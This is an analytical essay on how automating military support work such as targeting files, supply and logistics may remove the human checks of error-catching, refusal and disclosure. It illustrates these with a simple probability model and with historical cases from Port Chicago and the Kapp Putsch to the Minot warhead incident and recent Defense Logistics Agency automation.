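# Automating Military Support Work and the Loss of Human Checks

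## What support staff do and how they can check a military operation

Automating military support work means transferring supply, transport, repair, intelligence processing and administration from people to software and uncrewed vehicles. The software includes decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions that a person may accept or reject, and AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. Armed forces want these systems because software can go through more images than any team of analysts and does not make clerical errors from fatigue, and because nobody dies when a mine destroys a driverless truck.

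Some military support staff have slowed operations down, caught mistakes, refused to take part or told outsiders what was going on, though nobody hired them to do this. Automating their work may remove these checks. The loss would matter most in a crisis between states, where delay can give leaders time to think, and inside a state, where a ruler who needs fewer people can act with less consent. The size of the loss depends on what support staff do and what they can stop.

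### Who counts as support

A support role is military or civilian work that lets combat units fight without itself being combat. Which jobs count as support depends on the war. In *The Other End of the Spear*, McGrath (2007) sorted the units in the US Army's large deployments since 1917 by what they mainly did. He counted military police as combat troops if they guarded convoys in a guerrilla war, but not if they guarded a prison for American soldiers. By this method, combat troops made up 53% of the American army in France in November 1918, 39% of the army in Europe in 1945 and 25% of the force in Iraq in January 2005, including contractors and the base in Kuwait. Everyone else supplied, repaired, administered or housed the force.

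McGrath's average for the period since 1941, 32.5%, is only the midpoint between the highest and lowest shares. The study is also nearly twenty years old and covers one army's deployments abroad. It supports only a rough estimate that two thirds to three quarters of a modern expeditionary force does something other than fight.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for the US Congress, counts personnel by unit instead of by job. *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (CBO, 2021) puts about a third of US military personnel in major combat units and about another third in the units that support them. The rest work in administration and overhead, as do almost all of the Defense Department's 800,000 civilians. CBO's budget tool, last updated in May 2025, uses the same three categories. The combat units also include many support workers. McGrath found that only 54% of the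 soldiers in divisions and brigades since 1945 had combat jobs.

A squadron of twelve F-16 fighters has 420 military personnel of its own, and 1,260 once CBO adds its share of support and overhead. A squadron of twelve Reaper drones still has 380 people, and 1,020 with its support, even though the aircraft carry no pilots.

### One air strike, person by person

Suppose an F-16 is going to bomb a building where the enemy stores ammunition. First, a collection manager decides which satellite or drone to point at which place, and an imagery analyst reports what the building appears to be. A targeteer, a specialist in analysing targets, assembles a file on where the building is, what it does for the enemy, and what destroying it would achieve. Analysts at other intelligence agencies may then carry out target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. A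 weaponeer chooses a bomb and fuze to suit the building, and a certified analyst estimates the harm to civilians nearby. A judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when troops may use force.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes targeting as a team effort across specialities. Besides lawyers and intelligence staff, it lists strategists, who know the plan the strike is meant to serve, and operators, who have combat experience. The commander then approves the target, and planners enter it in the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to targets.

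Other staff prepare the bomb and the aircraft. Weeks before the strike, a supply specialist ordered the weapon, and a transport crew brought it to the base. A munitions crew now fits the guidance kit, and loaders hang the bomb under the wing. A fuels specialist tests the jet fuel for water and dirt before anyone pumps it. The crew chief, the mechanic responsible for that one aircraft, inspects it and repairs what is broken, and a maintenance supervisor signs the form that releases it for flight. If the target is far away, a tanker crew has to meet the aircraft at the right point to refuel it in the air. A contracting officer agreed the fuel supplier's terms earlier, and a certifying officer confirms that the bill is lawful and correct before the finance service pays it, often well after the strike.

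A human checkpoint is a step where an operation cannot continue until a person acts, which lets that person question, delay or stop it. The maintenance signature is a checkpoint because the aircraft cannot fly without it. Vetting often doesn't qualify, because American commanders request it mainly when a target carries a high risk of misidentification or may also serve civilians, and the agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike. The lawyer also advises the commander, who makes the decision. The certifying officer can hold up a payment, but probably for a strike that has already happened, so the delay could affect only later strikes, and only if the supplier stops deliveries.

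### Four ways to check an operation

Support staff can check a military operation by catching errors, refusing to do the work, or disclosing information to outsiders. The amount of work they can do also limits the operation. This limit and error-catching act as checks even if no one objects to the operation.

Support staff can limit an operation without intending to, because they can do only so much work. If a team can prepare ten target files a day, the campaign can plan only about ten targets a day, and the commander has to choose the ten that matter most. This restraint is crude because it limits strikes on good and bad targets alike. It also works only at steps the operation cannot skip. Where vetting is optional, a shortage of vetters may lead to more unvetted strikes.

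Support staff catch errors because they want the operation to succeed. A loader might notice the wrong fuze, or an analyst might notice washing on the roof of a supposed ammunition store, which suggests that people live there. Commanders generally welcome this. Software may well do it better than people for faults that somebody can define in advance, but signs like the washing are harder to anticipate.

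A refuser is someone who declines an order or task on legal, moral, political or safety grounds, as dock workers have done when they would not load arms. One fuels specialist who refuses has little effect if the sergeant can call another. The effect of a refusal depends on how many people join it, how scarce their skill is and how long it takes to replace them. Automation affects replacement time most, because a working program can immediately do an absent clerk's work.

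Disclosure means telling someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector, a legislator, a court or a journalist. It usually comes too late to affect the operation concerned, but it can affect later ones. It depends on access to records, and support staff have plenty because clerks, analysts and lawyers handle them. An automated office may keep better records than a human one, and an investigator who obtains them may learn more, but someone first has to know that there is something to investigate.

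### Friction and its price

Soldiers have long called much of this friction, and they mean it as a criticism. In *On War*, the nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word for the many small difficulties that make action in war slower and harder than planned. He compared it to the experience of a traveller who expects to finish two easy stages before night but finds no fresh horses, then hills, then bad roads in the dark. Weather causes friction, and so do people. An army looks like a machine but consists of individuals, and even "the most insignificant" man in a battalion can cause delay.

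Clausewitz wanted to reduce friction, and thought a general had to understand it in order to overcome it where possible. In the next chapter, he says that only an army's habituation to war can reduce it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) quotes another passage in which routine has a similar effect, and argues that the work armies have already made routine is the best candidate for automation. Its examples include logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, which are mostly support roles.

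Militaries have good reason to dislike friction, because it can delay an ambulance helicopter or ammunition for a unit under attack as easily as it can delay an atrocity. Anyone who defends human delay as a safeguard has to show that it slows bad orders more than sound ones.

### A model of the chain

A small model makes that condition exact. Call an order bad if it is unlawful or rests on a serious mistake, and sound otherwise. Suppose that k people handle each order, that each of them stops a bad one with probability p, and that they decide independently. A bad order gets through only if all k people let it through, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Each person also wrongly stops a sound order with probability q, so the chain holds up a share 1 − (1 − q)^k of the sound ones. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the results are these:

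| People in the chain | Bad orders that get through | Sound orders held up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% |

Ten people who each miss nine bad orders out of ten still stop about two thirds of them between them. They also hold up nearly a fifth of the legitimate work. (These values of p and q are illustrations, not measurements.)

Whether the eight extra people are worth having depends on how common bad orders are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are bad. A chain of ten people stops between four and five more of the bad orders than a chain of two, but it also delays about 142 more of the sound ones, or roughly 31 for each additional bad order stopped. If 100 of the 1,000 orders are bad, only about three more sound orders are delayed for each additional bad one stopped. The delays are acceptable if the bad order would have destroyed a hospital and the sound orders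 lose an hour, but terrible if the sound orders are medical evacuations.

By the same arithmetic, two people would stop as many bad orders as ten if each caught 41% of them instead of 10%, and they would hold up far fewer sound orders as long as q stayed low. Advocates of automation could aim for those rates, and good software might help two people reach them.

The weak assumption is that each person's chance of stopping a bad order is independent of the others'. Suppose that a database wrongly lists a clinic as an ammunition store. The targeteer, the weaponeer, the analyst who estimates civilian harm and the lawyer all read the same file and find no problem with the strike. Each has a close to zero chance of stopping it, and adding a fifth reader of the same file would not help. If half of all bad orders come from errors that nobody in the chain can see, at least half get through however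 long the chain is. Ten people then let through 67% of bad orders and two let through about 90%, which halves the longer chain's advantage. One person with a separate source, who looks at a new photograph or phones somebody in the town, could do more to stop such a strike than several additional readers.

People also differ in which errors they can see. A fuels specialist will very likely stop an aircraft over dirty fuel but can't stop it over a wrong address, because the specialist never sees the target file. Perhaps only half a dozen people could catch a mistaken target, however large the squadron is. Each of them may also check less carefully because they know about the other five.

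### Fewer people, different work or less time

Automation can weaken the chain without shortening it. Giving people less time lowers p, which is much harder to notice than the drop in k when someone is removed. If ten people keep their posts but each now catches 5% of bad orders instead of 10%, then 60% get through, about as many as if five of the ten had left. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, might also lower p.

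Moving a person to another task changes which faults they can catch. Lindsay distinguishes the jobs that a technology replaces from the work that it makes more valuable, which for AI is supplying good data and judging what to do with a prediction. An analyst who no longer searches images may instead check the examples from which the software learns. They will not see tonight's washing on the roof, but they may catch a fault that would have spoiled many later reports. The value of this exchange depends on which errors matter more and on whether the analyst has any power to halt an operation in the new job.

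A general verdict on "military AI" is therefore not very useful. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, and they treat decision support, weapons, logistics and office work separately. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts probably removes few human checks, but one that drafts target files can change k, p and q together.

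Staff cuts are a separate cause, though they often come in the same year as new software. In 1974 Congress made a political decision to set a minimum share of combat troops for the US forces in Germany, in what soldiers call the Nunn Amendment. McGrath links it, with some hesitation, to a long decline in headquarters staff, from 38% of the force in Germany in 1974 to 18% in Iraq in 2005. Over the longer period since the First World War, however, headquarters grew even as communications improved enormously. In Iraq the Army used fewer uniformed logisticians than in 1991 and relied heavily on contractors, so people still did the work but answered to a company.

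If an army halves the staff of a review office and gives those who remain an AI system, a later rise in errors could be due to the software or to the staff cuts. Finding out which requires comparing the office with one that made only one of these changes.

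## When support staff refused, delayed or exposed operations

The model of the chain depends on p, the chance that a person who handles a bad order will stop it. Nobody has measured p for a real armed force, but historians and reporters have recorded particular refusals, as well as occasions when very large numbers of people obeyed. Most of the refusals stopped little or nothing, though two helped bring down a coup. The German state railway's staff were among those who obeyed, and they ran the trains that carried Jews to the death camps.

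### Refusing dangerous work

On 17 July 1944 a cargo ship blew up while sailors were loading it with ammunition at Port Chicago, a naval depot near San Francisco, killing 320 people. The loaders were mostly Black sailors under white officers, and the officers had held "races" between loading teams, according to the National WWII Museum's *Navy Exonerates 256 Black Sailors Punished after 1944 Port Chicago Explosion* (2024). White sailors got leave after the disaster. Black sailors had to clear the wreckage and then go back to handling munitions without proper training or protective equipment, as Biden acknowledged in *Statement from President Joe Biden on U.S. Navy Port Chicago Exonerations* (2024). When the Navy ordered them to load ammunition at nearby Mare Island a few weeks later, 258 refused.

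The Black sailors who refused to load ammunition for the Navy in 1944 thought, with good reason, that the work would kill them; they did not object to the war. Loading ships took many people but, as the Navy then ran it, little training, so the Navy could replace them. It also threatened them with execution, according to ABA Journal (2024). All but 50 went back to work, and the ammunition kept moving. A court-martial convicted the 50 of mutiny and sentenced each to 15 years of hard labour, which the Navy later cut to between 17 and 29 months, according to Michigan Public's *The Navy exonerates 256 Black sailors unjustly punished over 1944 WWII port* (2024). In 2024 the Navy exonerated 256 of the men because it had tried them together and denied them a proper defence. It had dropped the other two convictions long before.

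The US Army treated a similar refusal in Iraq much more gently, court-martialling none of the soldiers involved. On 13 October 2004, soldiers of the 343rd Quartermaster Company, a reserve supply unit, refused to drive a fuel convoy from Tallil to Taji, near Baghdad. Insurgents often attacked the 360-kilometre route, and the fuel tankers had no armour. The soldiers told reporters that the mission was badly planned and too dangerous, as RFE/RL's *Iraq* (2004) recounts. First reports counted 18 refusers, but Associated Press (2004) later counted 23 reservists facing punishments such as extra duties or loss of rank.

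Other soldiers drove the convoy, which was a small part of the supply effort. The command above the 343rd delivered over a million gallons of fuel a day, an Army spokesman said in a briefing that CNN (2004) broadcast. But the refusal made commanders address the faults in the company's trucks. The Army admitted that some of the soldiers' concerns were "valid" and stood the whole company down for maintenance and retraining, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Defiance in Iraq*.

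Neither refusal is much evidence of a political or moral check, since both groups would presumably have done the same work for the same war under safer conditions. Fear doesn't distinguish well between bad orders and sound ones, because a lawful and necessary convoy can be just as dangerous as a pointless one. In the model, refusals over danger therefore raise q, the share of sound orders that people hold up, as well as p. Driverless trucks would clearly benefit the drivers by removing the danger, and with it this reason to refuse, but they would also remove the people who reported that the trucks were in poor condition.

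### Dockworkers and arms cargo

Dockworkers who refuse to load weapons usually object to what the weapons are for. In June 2025, dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, set aside 19 pallets of links, the small metal pieces that join machine-gun bullets into a belt, instead of loading them on a ship to Israel. Their union, the CGT, said it would not take part in what it called genocide in Gaza, an accusation Israel rejects. A union leader told AFP that once dockworkers refuse a shipment, nobody else can load it. AFP's *French dock workers block shipment of military material for Israel* (2025) reports that they loaded the ship's other containers as usual and that politicians on the French left praised them.

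The dockers knew what to look for because journalists had published the details. Disclose's *France to deliver equipment for machine guns in Israel* named the ship and gave the number of pallets and the day of loading. Two similar shipments had left the same port that April and May, and the dockers did not stop them. They could have refused to load those too, but they needed an outsider to tell them which pallets to look for.

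At Gioia Tauro in southern Italy, the workers depended on outsiders even more. The port moved the equivalent of 4.5 million standard containers in 2025, over 12,000 a day, and its dockers often can't tell what is inside them. In 2026 pro-Palestinian campaigners told the unions about containers of Indian steel that they believed would go to an Israeli ammunition maker. Dockers checked what they could, and the unions then filed complaints, picketed the port and got members of parliament to ask questions. By late October customs officers were holding 17 containers as possible military goods while Italy's arms-export authority decided what to do with them. This account comes from *Instruments of Death* (2026) by Progressive International, a campaigning organisation sympathetic to the strikers. Even so, it shows that state officials blocked the containers, while the dockworkers acted more like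 informants than refusers.

The terminal's operator fired one of the organisers, Domenico Macrì, in February 2023, before the steel arrived. He had worked in the port for about 20 years. He calls the dismissal political and is fighting it in court.

On 30 October 2026 dockworkers tried the same thing on a much larger scale. Organisers counted 113 ports in 22 countries and said the action could disrupt over 40% of Mediterranean cargo, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Against Arms Shipments at More Than 100 Ports Globally* (2026). Corbet (2026), in *Dockworkers worldwide strike against arms shipments and to demand better working conditions*, reported that the scale of disruption was unclear and that shipping experts expected little effect from a single day. Italy's general strike on the same day disrupted transport less than expected because the government ordered transport workers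 back. Some unions were also striking over working conditions and national budgets, so not every absent docker was refusing to handle arms. Shippers who know the date of a one-day strike can often send the cargo on another day.

### Railway workers against Kornilov

In August 1917, Russia had both a weak Provisional Government under Alexander Kerensky and the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies. General Lavr Kornilov, the army's supreme commander, sent a cavalry corps by train towards Petrograd, the capital, to crush the Soviet. Kerensky dismissed him, but Kornilov refused to step down.

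The generals expected trouble on the railways because railwaymen had stopped the Tsar's train that March, so they sent a railway engineering battalion ahead of the corps with all the equipment it needed. But they had not asked the soldiers whether they would fight the Soviet. Wladimir Woytinsky, who helped to organise the capital's defence, gives this account in *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*, a part of his memoir *Stormy Passage*.

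The railway union's executive committee telegraphed its members to report troop trains and to delay them by any means, including pulling up track. At Luga, south of Petrograd, railwaymen told General Krymov, who commanded the corps, that they had no locomotives. He threatened them with bayonets and gave them half an hour, and they produced the locomotives. But the line ahead was damaged and so full of wagons that clearing it would have taken a day. Elsewhere trains turned up on the wrong lines, and telegraph clerks held back Kornilov's orders. The corps ended up scattered along eight railways, often without food, and its regimental commanders did not know where their squadrons were. These details come from Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution*. Trotsky was a Bolshevik leader and was in a Petrograd prison during the march.

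The railwaymen had both political and selfish reasons to oppose Kornilov. He wanted martial law on the railways, and many of the men would have remembered its use against railway workers after the strikes of 1905, when the Tsar's government dismissed more than 59,000 of them.

Krymov's men never fought. While their trains stood still, soldiers and workers from the capital came out to talk to them, and the cavalrymen learned they were marching against the government they thought they were protecting. Krymov killed himself, and the government arrested Kornilov. Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*, credits the Soviet's mobilisation of armed workers and garrison soldiers as well as the railwaymen. Woytinsky thought the march would have failed regardless, writing in *Stormy Passage* that it depended on "the blind obedience of a handful of soldiers" against the wishes of most of the army. Both accounts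 fit the events if the railwaymen mainly contributed a delay of two or three days, which would not have stopped a determined corps but gave these men enough time to change their minds.

Nobody punished the railwaymen, since their side had won. After the Bolsheviks took power that autumn, the union threatened to stop the trains again unless the new government formed a coalition with the other socialist parties. The Bolsheviks negotiated, stalled, gave three ministries to one allied party and encouraged a rival union. In March 1918 they dissolved the old union's executive by decree. The threat worked much less well than it had against a general with one corps, because the government had time to divide the railwaymen.

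### Officials and bankers against Kapp

The Kapp Putsch in Germany began on the night before 13 March 1920, when a brigade of right-wing volunteers marched on Berlin. The defence minister asked his generals to resist the brigade, but nearly all of them refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The cabinet fled, its Social Democratic members called a general strike, and Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, declared himself chancellor.

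Arnold Brecht was a civil servant in the Chancellery during the Kapp Putsch in 1920. He remembered how unconvincing the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he was willing to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that under the constitution somebody else was chancellor, and left with the stamps. This is Brecht's own account, from a memoir excerpted in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966).

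The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the putschists, according to German History in Documents and Images. By 15 March the strike had stopped Berlin's traffic, gas, water and electricity, and on 17 March Kapp gave up. *Hetzpolitik — Aufbaupolitik*, a German article apparently from the same year, mocks the plotters for failing to occupy the Reichsbank, the post, the telegraph office and the railway ministry.

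Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the shallowness of the venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top ministry officials. He was one of those loyal officials and may slightly overstate their importance. Officials in the eastern provinces went along with Kapp, and missing stamps probably did less than a strike of perhaps 12 million people. The loyal officials kept their posts because their government was back within days.

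Brecht, whom the Nazi government dismissed within days, also offers an explanation for why the same civil service gave way to Hitler in 1933. In both crises, he says, most senior officials supported the President. In 1920 the putsch was directed against the President, so supporting him meant refusing Kapp. In 1933 the President himself had appointed Hitler chancellor, so supporting him meant serving Hitler. If he is right, the officials who refused Kapp were not disobeying but obeying one of two rival authorities, and in 1933 there was only one authority to obey.

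### Intelligence staff who refused or leaked

In September 2014, 43 reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, published a letter refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. They said that the unit gathered private information, such as health problems or sexual orientation, about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel used it to press them to become informers. The army said it had no record of such abuses. About 200 other members of the unit signed a letter against the refusers, and the army later dismissed the 43 from reserve duty. Unit 8200 has thousands of staff, and there is no sign that it collected less intelligence after the refusal.

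Eleven years earlier, a single lieutenant in the same unit had achieved more by stopping an air strike, as Ronen Bergman recounts in *Rise and Kill First* (2018). After a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv in January 2003, the air force prepared to bomb a Palestinian building and waited for the unit to confirm that people were inside. The lieutenant believed the aim was to kill whoever happened to be there, which he thought was plainly illegal. He withheld the confirmation until the opportunity had passed, and his superiors called off the strike. The army removed him from his post but did not put him on trial.

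His post was a true human checkpoint because an operation depended on him and, for a short time, nobody else could act in his place. The 43 reservists of 2014 had greater numbers and a public platform, but no particular operation depended on any of them.

Daniel Hale's job included no step at which he could hold up an operation. He worked on the American drone programme in Afghanistan as an Air Force intelligence analyst. Later, as a contractor at a mapping agency, he copied secret documents and gave them to a reporter, and *The Intercept* published them in October 2015. According to the documents, during about five months of one campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, nearly nine out of ten people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. Hale said he acted out of guilt over the killing of innocent people. In July 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

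Nobody outside the government read about those strikes until at least two years after they took place. Hale revealed figures that the government had withheld from the public, but too late to save anyone they described, and the drone programme continued. He was also punished more severely than any of the reservists. A person deciding whether to leak can expect a severe penalty and a late, uncertain benefit, which is probably one reason so few people do it.

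### The railwaymen who ran the deportation trains

Trains carried up to three million Jews to ghettos, camps and killing sites during the Second World War. The Deutsche Reichsbahn, the German state railway, drew up the timetables and supplied the wagons. Raul Hilberg, the historian who reconstructed this traffic from railway documents, found that the Reichsbahn billed for the journeys by the kilometre at the third-class fare, with half price for children under ten and a discount for large groups. In July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the second-highest official in the transport ministry, wrote to Heinrich Himmler's staff that a train with 5,000 Jews was going from Warsaw to Treblinka every day.

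Historians know of no strike or collective refusal by German railway staff against these trains. Yet the staff had much the same physical power to disrupt trains as the men at Luga. They could have claimed a shortage of locomotives or sent a train up the wrong line, and the demands of the war gave them plausible excuses every day.

The circumstances were different in almost every other way. The Nazis had destroyed the free trade unions in 1933, so no union committee could telegraph instructions to railway workers. Germany had no rival government for them to obey instead. Many staff shared the regime's hatred of Jews or didn't care what happened to them. The work was also divided into small tasks. Walter Stier, who scheduled special trains in occupied Poland, told Claude Lanzmann in the film *Shoah* (1985) that he had stayed at his desk and never seen one of the trains, and that he had not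 known what Treblinka was. Viewers have good reason to doubt the second claim, but the first is entirely believable.

Fear of punishment explains less of the compliance than one might expect. Christopher Browning points out in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning was writing about men ordered to shoot. A wartime rail strike would certainly have brought arrests, but an individual timetable clerk who asked for a transfer probably risked far less. A German court put Ganzenmüller on trial in 1973, but he fell ill and the trial never finished.

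The regime needed thousands of people to cooperate in the deportations, and it got them. This is evidence against the argument that a large support staff protects against atrocity.

### Six nuclear warheads that nobody noticed

People can also fail to catch mistakes even when they have no objection to checking for them. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber to be flown to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. Six of the missiles carried nuclear warheads, though none should have.

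The Air Force's investigation found that the crew in the storage building did not examine all the missiles, the crew that towed them to the aircraft did not verify them, and the control centre did not look them up in its database. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. The loaded aircraft stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew south the next morning. About 36 hours passed before an airman at Barksdale noticed something different about the missiles and raised the alarm. The Air Force relieved several commanders, and dozens of airmen lost their certification to handle nuclear weapons.

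If those four checks had been independent and each had caught nine out of ten such mistakes, only one mistake in 10,000 would have got past all four. It is much more likely that the checks failed together, because staff at Minot had become used to informal shortcuts.

Software is also good at this kind of check. The rule was simple, the missiles were numbered, and the database had the right information. A system that blocked the release of a missile until somebody scanned it would probably have stopped the error in the storage building. Instead, a person caught it by looking at the missiles, but only after they had been flown across the country.

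### When refusal worked

The cases differ most in how quickly someone else could do the work and whether the people who refused had another authority to obey.

| Case | Who refused | Could others do the work in time? | Rival authority to obey? | Effect on the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Chicago, 1944 | 258 sailors, then 50 | Yes | No | Loading went on |
| Fuel convoy, Iraq, 2004 | 23 soldiers | Yes | No | Convoy ran; Army checked the trucks |
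| Fos-sur-Mer, 2025 | The port's dockers | No, according to their union | No | Cargo missed its ship |
| Kornilov, 1917 | Railwaymen along many lines | Not fast enough | Yes | March collapsed |
| Kapp, 1920 | Millions of strikers, most senior officials | No | Yes | Coup ended in days |
| Israeli air strike, 2003 | One lieutenant | No | No | Strike called off |
| Unit 8200, 2014 | 43 reservists | Yes | No | No visible effect |
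| Deportation trains | No known group | Probably not | No | Trains ran |

The number of people who refuse seems to matter mainly because larger groups take longer to replace. One man was enough in 2003 because the army had no time to find another. At Mare Island, 258 were too few because the Navy had time to threaten most of them into returning. Coordination also makes replacement slower, but over a larger area. A lone signalman at Luga would have delayed Krymov by an hour, but a union that could reach every station left him with nowhere to go. The last row shows that a task can be hard to reassign and still go ahead if nobody refuses it.

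When authority is divided, support staff who refuse an order can think of their refusal as loyalty. They are also less likely to be punished, since the side giving the order may lose. Authority was divided in both of the large political successes. This suggests that support staff protect better against a usurper than against a recognised government that orders something terrible. That is a serious limitation, because recognised governments give most military orders.

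Knowledge should be on the list too, because people can't refuse on principle if they don't know what their work is for. The dockers needed a tip, and Krymov's cavalry changed sides once somebody told them where they were going.

Eight cases cannot prove any of this. They come from different countries and centuries, and other features separate the successes from the failures. Kapp and Kornilov, for example, both planned poorly. A more careful plotter would have occupied the central bank on the first morning.

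### Cases that nobody recorded

The larger problem is that refusals leave more of a record than routine work does. A mutiny trial produces files and a picket produces photographs, but a fuel convoy that leaves on time produces only a line in a log. The 343rd is famous for one morning's refusal, while thousands of other American convoys in Iraq left as ordered. The seventeen containers that made news at Gioia Tauro are about as much cargo as the port handles in a few minutes. Someone who knew only the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often support staff refuse.

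Some refusals never reach the record. A clerk who dislikes an order can deliberately lose the form, and a mechanic can report a fault that isn't real. The railwaymen at Luga began by claiming to have no locomotives, and if Krymov had believed them, his report would have described a shortage rather than a refusal. No one knows how common such hidden refusals are in ordinary operations. They don't always serve good ends, because people also stall out of laziness or prejudice, or to protect a friend.

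Counting accidents understates how well people catch mistakes, just as counting mutinies overstates how often they refuse. The Air Force investigated Minot because the checks failed. If the storage crew had looked at every missile that morning and swapped the wrong ones, there would have been no inquiry and nobody would cite the case. Investigators hear about the errors that everyone missed, but seldom about those that a loader or clerk corrected. An armed force could estimate p more reliably by planting harmless errors in routine paperwork and counting how many its staff caught, then repeating the test after it installed the software.

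## Supply, transport and repair

An armed force that wanted to plant errors and count how many its staff caught could start with supply, because clerks there handle thousands of similar records a day and software already does part of the work. For example, a planner predicts how many truck fuel pumps the army will need, a unit with a broken truck asks for one, and someone decides which units get the pumps in stock. A scheduler then finds a vehicle to carry the pump, a driver delivers it and a mechanic fits it. The driver sees the road but may not know that an offensive is coming, while the planner may know this but never sees the truck.

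### Forecasting demand

In the United States the planner probably works for the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies most of the consumable goods that American forces use, from clothing and fuel to spare parts. Supply planners can learn of an operation early, since armies need supplies before they move. In January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had sent blood for the wounded towards the Ukrainian border, which they took as a sign that it was preparing to invade. Somebody in the Russian supply system must have known sooner. A planner who learns of an operation early could disclose it, but can refuse very little. A forecast covers many months and many units, so nobody can hold up one operation by predicting too few fuel pumps.

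People have not been especially good at planning military supplies. Bella (2026), in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, reports that the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) plans adequately for 60% of its items, buys too much for 20% and too little for the other 20%. The work is hard, because 80% of the agency's five million items average no orders in a year, and suppliers of most stocked items need over six months to deliver. But DLA's published forecast is three percentage points less accurate than one that simply repeats past demand. Forecasts from the armed services improve the agency's own only a quarter of the time, so a unit's knowledge of its own plans apparently helps much less than one would expect.

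In March 2025 DLA used a machine-learning model that had analysed ten years of purchases to change 165,000 of its estimates of how long suppliers take to deliver. The agency expects the model to cut the error in these estimates by 32 days. Planners rejected some of its recommendations because not everyone trusted it, and they argued about the exceptions in late-night phone calls. It would be easy to check whether the planners were right by comparing the rejected recommendations with actual delivery times since then.

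Other gains look smaller. When the Army shared its internal records of parts for Bradley fighting vehicles, simulated forecasts for fast-moving items became 8% more accurate, but almost 80% of items showed no improvement. DLA is still developing a machine-learning forecast of demand itself.

### Requests and orders

A clerk who handles a request for truck pumps sees a part number, a quantity and the name of a unit. If a company with 20 trucks asks for 200 pumps, the clerk can phone to ask whether somebody typed an extra zero. But the clerk cannot tell from this information whether a truck will carry food or take prisoners to an illegal jail, and so has little basis for refusing on principle.

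Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), said in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) that the agency already handled about 10,000 automated contract orders a day in November 2025. He wanted the next systems to finish orders without having to "kick out" the difficult ones for a person to fix. Sending those orders to a person is a well-placed human check, because people see only the orders that don't fit the rules.

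Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 fail and that a clerk spends five minutes on each. That makes 200 orders and about 17 hours of work a day, most of it on wrong codes and missing addresses. Software that repaired 190 of them would give a clerk time to look properly at the ten strangest. Software that repaired all 200 would save another 50 minutes a day and remove the checkpoint. (The 2% and the five minutes are illustrations.)

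*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that the agency had nearly 200 bots built on AI agents running autonomously in routine use by September 2026. According to DefenceTalk, the agency used simpler bots in 109 processes around 2021, 86 of which needed no human involvement. These figures do not show that automation has doubled, because the first counts bots and the second counts processes.

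The Defense Logistics Agency's published examples are mundane. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes bots at one branch that route referrals, notify suppliers and fetch proof-of-delivery receipts. They completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or some 14 minutes per record. Employees who know the work build the bots and test them before release. Someone fetching these receipts by hand might have spotted a forged signature, so the loss, if there is one, is mostly in fraud detection. The agency also uses models to detect unreliable suppliers, and these may well catch more fraud than fetching the receipts by hand did. Contracting staff also still have their own legal duties.

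Some of the informal contact between units and clerks is disappearing too. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts says he wants customers to track and cancel orders themselves, without waiting to talk to anyone. Most callers only ask where their order is, and they will be glad not to wait. But clerks probably also learned from a few of those calls that something had gone wrong at the caller's unit.

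DLA's leaders say they do not intend AI to replace staff. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Roberts called AI a decision enabler rather than a decision maker and said that AI systems are not yet completely trustworthy. Bots can still do the work of more than a dozen employees, according to the same article. In July 2026 the agency opened a centre to speed up its use of AI. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) reports that one of the centre's first aims is to cut the number of steps in complex processes. In the model of the chain, cutting steps lowers k, the number of people who handle each order, even if nobody loses a job.

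### Allocating scarce supplies

Supply staff have more power when supplies are short. If three brigades want ammunition and there is enough for two, someone has to recommend which one goes without. A logistics officer can also tell a commander that shells will run out on the fourth day of a plan. The commander may overrule the officer but will still be short of shells. An officer who thought the plan criminal could exaggerate the shortage, much as the railwaymen at Luga claimed to have no locomotives.

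Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that a Marine planner has to query several databases and build a spreadsheet to find out whether a deployed unit has what it needs, and that gathering the data for the whole Pacific can take several days. Manifest, the Marine Corps' "logistics decision engine" from the company Tagup, combines the databases and compares plans by readiness, cost and risk. A handful of Marine units already use it, but the Marines' Pacific command is still testing whether it can do the same for the whole theatre within hours. Tagup says that Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% with no loss of readiness, but the company sells the program and gives no details of the comparison.

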